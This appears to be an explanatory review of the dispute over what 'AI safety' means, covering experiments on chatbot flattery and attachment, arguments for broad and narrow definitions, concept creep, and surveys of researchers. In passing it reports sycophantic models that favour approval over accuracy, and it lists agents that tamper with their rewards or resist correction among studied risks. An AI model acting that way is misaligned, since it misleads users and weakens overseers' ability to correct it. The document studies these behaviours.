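Sycophancy can do harm without personalization. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side readily or didn't. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In a separate experiment with 804 people and imaginary conflicts, the differences were 62% and 28%. But participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. The researchers measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not whether they later apologized.

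In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots flatter users more when they have information about them. They recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 American students, who sent 90 messages each on average. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations. A short memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. However, Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so personal information isn't the only possible cause.

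Users are sometimes right, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when a claim called for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users and gave them to 14 models, either alone or after a one-paragraph profile. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while another user's profile made little difference. The rise ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation about maths and science came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

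The comparison with someone else's profile is strong evidence that the match between profile and user matters, not just the extra text. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the messages to invite agreement, so their figures don't show how often real users receive bad advice. They also found less evidence than expected that human raters are to blame. In three collections of preference data, the answers people chose were only slightly more agreeable than the ones they rejected, and agreement was often appropriate.

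*OP-Bench* (2026) tests for a kind of sycophancy that only a chatbot with a memory can show. The tester refers to something the user supposedly said earlier, and the chatbot fails if it claims to remember.

### Four weeks with a friendly model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied emotional reliance in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the model's friendliness by adding *λv* to its internal activations, where *v* is a pattern associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour and claims of feelings. They used five values of *λ*, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They also randomly assigned participants to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier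 chats.

On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions of the model reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and 2.7 points more reliance than people who used the colder ones. They also rated the model 11 points more engaging in the first session, but this difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

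Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although participants noticed it, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with the feature and 33.0 without. Memory raised their rating of the model as a friend by 3.0 points, while warmth raised it by 14.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a friendly manner encourages attachment, but weak evidence that personalization does.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the time spent, so lonely people may have talked for longer. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

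### Deleting the word from the title

One way to check whether a label describes a paper is to remove the label from the title and see what changes. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025), for example, covers uses in education and healthcare and has a section on risks. It would probably read much the same if its title said "personalization" instead of "personalized alignment".

| Work | Label in the title | Same work without the label? | Harm essential to the work? |
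|---|---|---|---|
| *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* | Alignment | Mostly | No |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Alignment | Mostly | No |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2024 | Alignment | Mostly | Yes, alongside benefits |
| In and colleagues | Safety | No | Yes |
| Jain and colleagues | Neither | Not applicable | Yes |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Neither | Not applicable | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Neither | Not applicable | Yes |
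| Kirk and colleagues, 2025 | Neither | Not applicable | Yes |

The four experiments on flattery and attachment could only have been designed with a harm in mind, but none has "safety" or "alignment" in its title. Papers on whose values a model should reflect are more likely to have "alignment" in theirs. Using the word isn't necessarily relabelling, since one of its ordinary meanings is fitting a model to its users' values.

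Some personalization research involves both taste and safety. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (2026), a student project at Delft University of Technology, argues that a general safety standard is too limited because people differ in what offends them. Hiding swear words from someone who dislikes them is a matter of taste, but protecting someone from abuse is safety under the broad definition. Calling both "safety" would extend the word to milder harms, a change known as vertical concept creep.

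Sycophancy is the strongest candidate for a safety problem under the narrow definition, because a model that optimizes for approval at the expense of accuracy has a goal its makers probably didn't intend. Emotional reliance and most of the medical cases in U-SafeBench fit only the broad definition, unless the harm comes from misalignment or deliberate misuse.

No study appears to have counted how often personalization researchers call their work safety or alignment, so the amount of relabelling is unknown. Searching titles for those words wouldn't give a reliable count, because the search would include surveys of users' tastes and miss all four experiments in the table.

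## What do researchers say for and against a broad meaning?

Researchers who want "AI safety" to cover every kind of harm from AI argue that the harms have common causes and that a broad field would prevent more of them. Those who prefer a narrower meaning reply that a term that covers every harm no longer helps people find, fund or defend work on the worst dangers. Each side also thinks the other has changed what the term meant.

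### Harm as the only test

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition of AI safety. They think many researchers would accept it if asked, but that in practice the field often treats work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They therefore ask which concept of safety would be best, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a concept that explains why the field's central research belongs together and that helps to reduce harm.

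Researchers compare the broad definition with two narrower views. The catastrophe-centred view limits AI safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. The engineering-centred view limits it to work that uses safety engineers' methods, such as listing a system's hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that both views leave out research that nearly everyone considers central. Most technical researchers experiment on existing models, and what they learn about attacks or interpretability applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing such things. Limiting safety to catastrophes would separate these two problems. Engineers' methods also don't suit the philosophical question of whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, so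 limiting safety to engineering would exclude work on it.

To show that the broad definition would also reduce harm, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and uses the same test to choose which experts to consult. The second considers only catastrophic harm, and the third considers only engineering projects. The first should prevent the most harm because it never rejects a better project for addressing the wrong kind of harm or using the wrong method.

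Someone who fears extinction might object that catastrophes would get less attention in the first community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. The community would still put that work first if it prevented more harm than other work, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't.

This reply works only if people can compare the projects. Suppose one project would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 100,000, while another would save 20 lives by correcting faulty medical software. The first would save 10 lives on average, so the second is better. But if the first lowered the chance by one in 10,000, it would save 100 lives on average and be the better choice. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so two researchers who both want to prevent as much harm as possible could rank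 these projects in opposite orders.

The comparison also assumes that the broad community has perfect judgement. A real field with a broad name might favour work that addresses easily measured harms or is popular with funders. In that case, reserving some money for preventing catastrophes could prevent more harm than letting every project compete for all of it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify a similar bias in narrow fields. Two teams could run the same experiment on a present-day model, but only the team that presented it as relevant to dangerous future systems would count as doing safety research. People who present their work that way mostly already accept the catastrophe-centred view, so a narrow field would exclude others whose results are just as useful.

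Some researchers who favor a broad meaning want conferences to accept work on both social and catastrophic harms, and AI companies to combine their ethics and safety teams. They also want safety funders to support projects that don't mention catastrophe. Renaming the narrow field "existential safety" wouldn't satisfy them, because they object to separating the two kinds of research.

### An older and wider field?

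In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) use published research to argue that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work engineers have long done on aircraft, medicines and computer networks. In their view, presenting it mainly as a response to existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives and mislead the public about what the field does. It could also turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general.

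They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following citations from eleven influential papers. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

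They sorted the papers by the kind of risk each one addressed. The table lists the eight kinds from most to least common.

| Kind of risk | What researchers studied |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifiers that fail on mislabelled or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, or models that are slow to retrain when requirements change |
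| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals don't match people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break rules while they learn |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberately altered inputs and poisoned training data |
| Changing conditions | Systems that meet situations unlike their training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction |

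The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the breadth of the research challenges the common association of AI safety with existential risk. They add that they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

Their search made a broad result likely, however, because searching for "robust" finds a lot of robustness research, whether or not its authors call it AI safety. Requiring a safety motive removed some of it, but the two researchers decided which motives qualified. Silva and Oduro would have put much of the work on noise and outliers under reliability or general machine learning.

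The search also missed most of the places where the existential-safety community publishes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints. Their review is good evidence that peer-reviewed research on making AI safe is much wider than existential risk, but weaker evidence about what people meant by "AI safety". Their chart of publications starts in 2015, so the claim that the field is older rests mainly on the history of safety engineering rather than on the papers they reviewed.

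### Rights, democracy and "all values under the sun"

Other supporters of a broad meaning start from what safety should protect. In a 2023 article in *Science*, which Fearnley and Habli quote, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson cited years of research on technology in society. They said it showed that people harm democracy, justice and individual rights when they use unchecked digital technologies to seek money and influence. They argued that making advanced AI safe therefore includes "understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

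John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's AI ethics institute, made the opposite complaint after Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. He said the declaration that governments signed there stretched safety beyond catastrophe and "threats to life and limb" to "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer Tasioulas because their definition leaves out much of the research on AI and values. It excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over others, since that isn't mainly a question about harm. It also excludes attempts to get justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and hopeful projects such as using AI to create new forms of political representation. Research on whether fairness can be measured at all may be valuable, but it isn't necessarily an attempt to prevent harm.

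Supporters of a broad meaning also disagree about these exclusions. Both pairs of researchers would consider it a safety problem if AI-generated propaganda distorted an election. But suppose a company runs a fair and accurate AI system that decides which political posts people see. Someone who values democracy might object that nobody gave the company that authority, even if its decisions harmed no one. Lazar and Nelson's argument seems to make this lack of authority a safety problem, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably leave it to political philosophy. The supporters therefore don't share a single definition, and Tasioulas's complaint applies more to Lazar and Nelson's version.

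### Separate names for separate problems

People in the existential-safety community mainly worry that the label no longer identifies their problem. ARCHES, the 2020 research agenda on existential safety, provides some evidence for this. Critch and Krueger wrote in its preface that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, although "AI safety" had been in use for years and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was already a standard reference. They also stated that their agenda neglected many other safety and social issues, an omission that is easier to justify under a narrower name.

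In the Semafor news article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky thought stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly needed different names. He thought broadening definitions was usually foolish because it is better to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name the specific danger they meant, such as deepfakes.

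This argument supports separate names better than it supports separate research. A funder who wants to prevent extinction can find relevant work more easily if that work has its own name. But two harms with different names can have the same technical cause, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of hate speech and bomb-making instructions shows. Researchers who studied them completely separately might miss a solution to both.

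Yudkowsky also guessed that AI bias researchers, many of whom scorned extinction risk, were broadening every term for work on preventing human extinction in order to kill that work. He gave no evidence for this. Krueger instead says that the existential-safety community itself broadened the term "AI safety" to seem more respectable.

Albergotti argued on political grounds for a narrower meaning. People divide along party lines on questions such as how an image generator should depict different ethnic groups, but almost everyone wants to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. If both count as AI safety, opponents of diversity programmes may turn against the whole field. An attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that safety could become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI".

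He compared the situation to making the US agency for workplace safety also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He argued that no single agency or profession could do all of that well. His argument is more convincing for a government agency, which has one budget and one head, than for a research field, where people can specialize, as surgeons and psychiatrists do within medicine.

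In the same piece, Nelson replied that the narrow meaning was the new one. She said that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithmic systems first, and had "always included a broad definition of safety". The British government had then tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Nelson also denied that the broad meaning was partisan. She said the American approach covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers, all of which had some support in both parties.

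Nelson's history describes work on safe algorithms more accurately than it describes the use of the phrase "AI safety". In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed concrete problems in AI safety and put fairness and privacy in a separate class. Albergotti wrote that a small group worried about catastrophe had used the phrase for most of the previous decade, and that until recently people working on bias and surveillance had seen their fields as separate.

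Later events partly support Albergotti's political prediction. Britain's renamed institute dropped bias from its work but kept biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and NIST stopped asking for experts in AI safety or AI fairness. It is unclear whether the broad meaning caused these changes. A government that disliked regulation might have dropped the word "safety" even if it had only ever meant preventing catastrophe.

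### Objections from people who study present harms

Some people who work on AI's existing harms also want to avoid the word "safety". In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned them against the "broad political banner" that US Vice President Kamala Harris had just offered. Harris had said that AI policy should deal with threats to humanity as well as to individuals and communities. Chen agreed that this was clever politics but thought it would restrict the solutions people could propose.

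Chen relies on a historical comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration promoted racial equality partly as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. Murakawa argues that by opposing only lawless violence, the administration made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers then concentrated on improving police procedures, and American prisons kept growing.

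Chen expected something similar to happen with AI. If everyone agrees to call the goal safety, activists may demand better audits and reports but have less room to question whether companies should collect so much data or weaken workers' bargaining power. Chen and Yudkowsky, who agree on little else, both fear that their own concern would be neglected under a shared label. Chen's comparison describes a possible danger but doesn't show that it has happened. The fairness researchers in Silva and Oduro's count mostly kept their own conferences and vocabulary while safety research grew.

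Wang (2024) explains in *Contesting AI Safety* that a vague word can also be useful. Wang thinks "safety" serves in AI policy as a "boundary object", a term from sociology for something that different groups can share and work on without agreeing exactly what it is. President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, used the word for subjects ranging from civil rights to biological security, so people with very different worries could support the same document.

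The vagueness makes it harder to decide whether a particular model is safe. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included discrimination among the harms to prevent, with SB 1047, a California bill mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could pass the bill's test while discriminating against job applicants, or satisfy the blueprint and still cause a disaster. Wang also warns that a vague term lets people bring in other aims. For example, officials can present restrictions on chip sales to China as a safety measure, even though rivalry between the two countries might itself make a catastrophe more likely.

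Another proposal would divide the subject by cause instead of severity. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. By this definition, a system that escapes human control is a safety problem, and so is unintentionally biased lending software. A terrorist using a chatbot to design a weapon is mainly a security problem. The definition would not give the existential-safety community the term it wants, because it leaves out much deliberate misuse but keeps many everyday harms.

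### How a concept creeps

Fearnley and Habli study how the meaning of "safety" has widened, without arguing for or against the change. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. One of his examples was bullying, a word researchers in the 1970s used for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. Haslam used "vertical creep" for the word's later extension to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintentional act, and "horizontal creep" for its extension to different kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or harassing someone online.

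To show that the meaning of "safety" has broadened, Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition, which covers only harm to health, property and the environment. They choose it because many researchers already describe AI safety as part of safety engineering, industrial standards use the definition, and engineers broadly agree on what it means. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that safety scientists have other definitions.

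The meaning of safety has since gradually expanded to include two new kinds of harm, systemic injustice (such as hiring software that discriminates) and existential risk. In 2024, the British AI Safety Institute still counted "biased outputs and reasoning" among the properties relevant to safety.

Vertical creep has extended "safety" to cover milder psychological harm. Engineers used to worry about trauma, or about a cockpit display so crowded that it overwhelmed the pilot. Some researchers now propose safety tests that measure a chatbot's effect on users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli also see vertical creep in the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative systems that are likely to cause psychological harm but doesn't define such harm.

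Fearnley and Habli think researchers widened the meaning of "AI safety" largely because the technology gave them new problems to describe. A conventional control system in a nuclear power station followed fixed rules and did one job, so engineers could list most of the ways it might fail. A chatbot talks to millions of people about almost anything and adapts to each of them, so it can cause kinds of harm that older machines couldn't.

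Which subjects look like additions to AI safety depends on where an account of the field starts. The table compares Fearnley and Habli's starting point with the one in Krueger's history, in which the community was first concerned with extinction and later with other harms too.

| Subject | Starting from safety engineering | Starting from existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm that injures a worker | Original | Added |
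| A system that takes over weapons and causes a lasting catastrophe | Added (horizontal creep) | Original |
| Hiring software that discriminates | Added (horizontal creep) | Added |
| AI propaganda that weakens trust in democracy | Added (horizontal creep) | Added |
| A chatbot that makes users anxious | Added (vertical creep) | Added |

An engineer could therefore say that research on extinction diluted the meaning of safety, while someone worried about extinction could say the same of research on robot arms. Both would see research on discrimination as an addition. Nelson would not, because in her history the first researchers already had a broad idea of safety, so there was no narrow original meaning to dilute.

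"Creep" also suggests that one community slowly stretched one concept. That fits engineers who began to include psychological harm, but it fits existential risk less well, because the people who worried about superintelligence had their own ideas and institutions before they adopted the name "AI safety". The broad meaning may partly come from several groups using the same word for different things, rather than from one concept spreading. Fearnley and Habli rely mostly on definitions from government documents and research papers, which makes it hard to distinguish the two explanations.

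They see two main benefits in a wider concept. It encourages people who manage risk to look beyond the model and consider how users, institutions and different harms affect one another. It could also improve engineers' safety cases, because if "safe" can mean many things, developers have to specify which harms they have dealt with and for whom. The second benefit is still mostly a hope, since by their own account safety cases still focus mainly on physical harm, and work on ethical or existential risks is only beginning.

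The drawbacks of a broad meaning include disputes over who belongs in the field, a workload that no discipline could manage, and a term so broad that it becomes useless in practice. It may also be harder to decide who is responsible for a problem if fairness belongs to safety, ethics and governance all at once. Fearnley and Habli add that confusing safety with other good qualities makes safetywashing easier. But they think too narrow a definition would miss real harms, and they recommend that people state which definition they are using.

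### What researchers have told surveys

Most of these arguments come from a few dozen people who chose to write about definitions. Surveys have reached far more AI researchers, but their questions were about risks and priorities rather than the term "AI safety".

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey of this kind in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and 5.3% of those invited finished it. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, so it doesn't show how researchers' views have changed since.

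One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. These are some of the results.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
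| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 3% named existential risk, which they describe as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers. But the figure depends on how the categories are grouped. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI and loss of human agency would raise it to as much as 10.4%. Also adding malicious use, some of which the narrow definition covers, would raise it to as much as 21%. No single worry dominated, and bias was only slightly more common than alignment and control.

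A survey that asks researchers for only one worry also leaves out their others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that in an earlier survey by the research project AI Impacts, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A researcher could give that answer and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The two surveys' questions therefore skew the results in opposite directions.

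In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men. A change in who works on AI could therefore change which risks the field considers most important, even if nobody changed their mind.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by importance and by how much progress more work could bring. The 53 respondents favoured ways to detect danger early, such as testing whether models can deceive people or help with cyber-attacks and weapons. This supports priorities close to the narrow definition, but the survey's organizers chose which areas respondents could rate. Two versions of *Expert Survey* also use different names for the same research, "AI safety and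 security" in one and "AI reliability and security" in the other.

Other surveys have used "AI safety" in ways that affect the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, partly to find "key objections to AI safety". That phrase makes more sense if safety means a set of claims about extreme risk than if it is defined broadly, since few people object to preventing harm.

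In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. One version of the question defined that research, so the result measures support for what the survey described, not researchers' own views of what safety includes. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% support, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but warned that different definitions might explain the rise.

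None of these surveys reports asking researchers whether "AI safety" has been diluted, or which projects they would include under it. A survey could describe several projects, such as one on biased lending software and one on deceptive models, and ask which count as AI safety. It could also ask respondents to guess a paper's subject from the label alone. If they usually guessed wrong, that would be direct evidence that readers can no longer learn much from the name.
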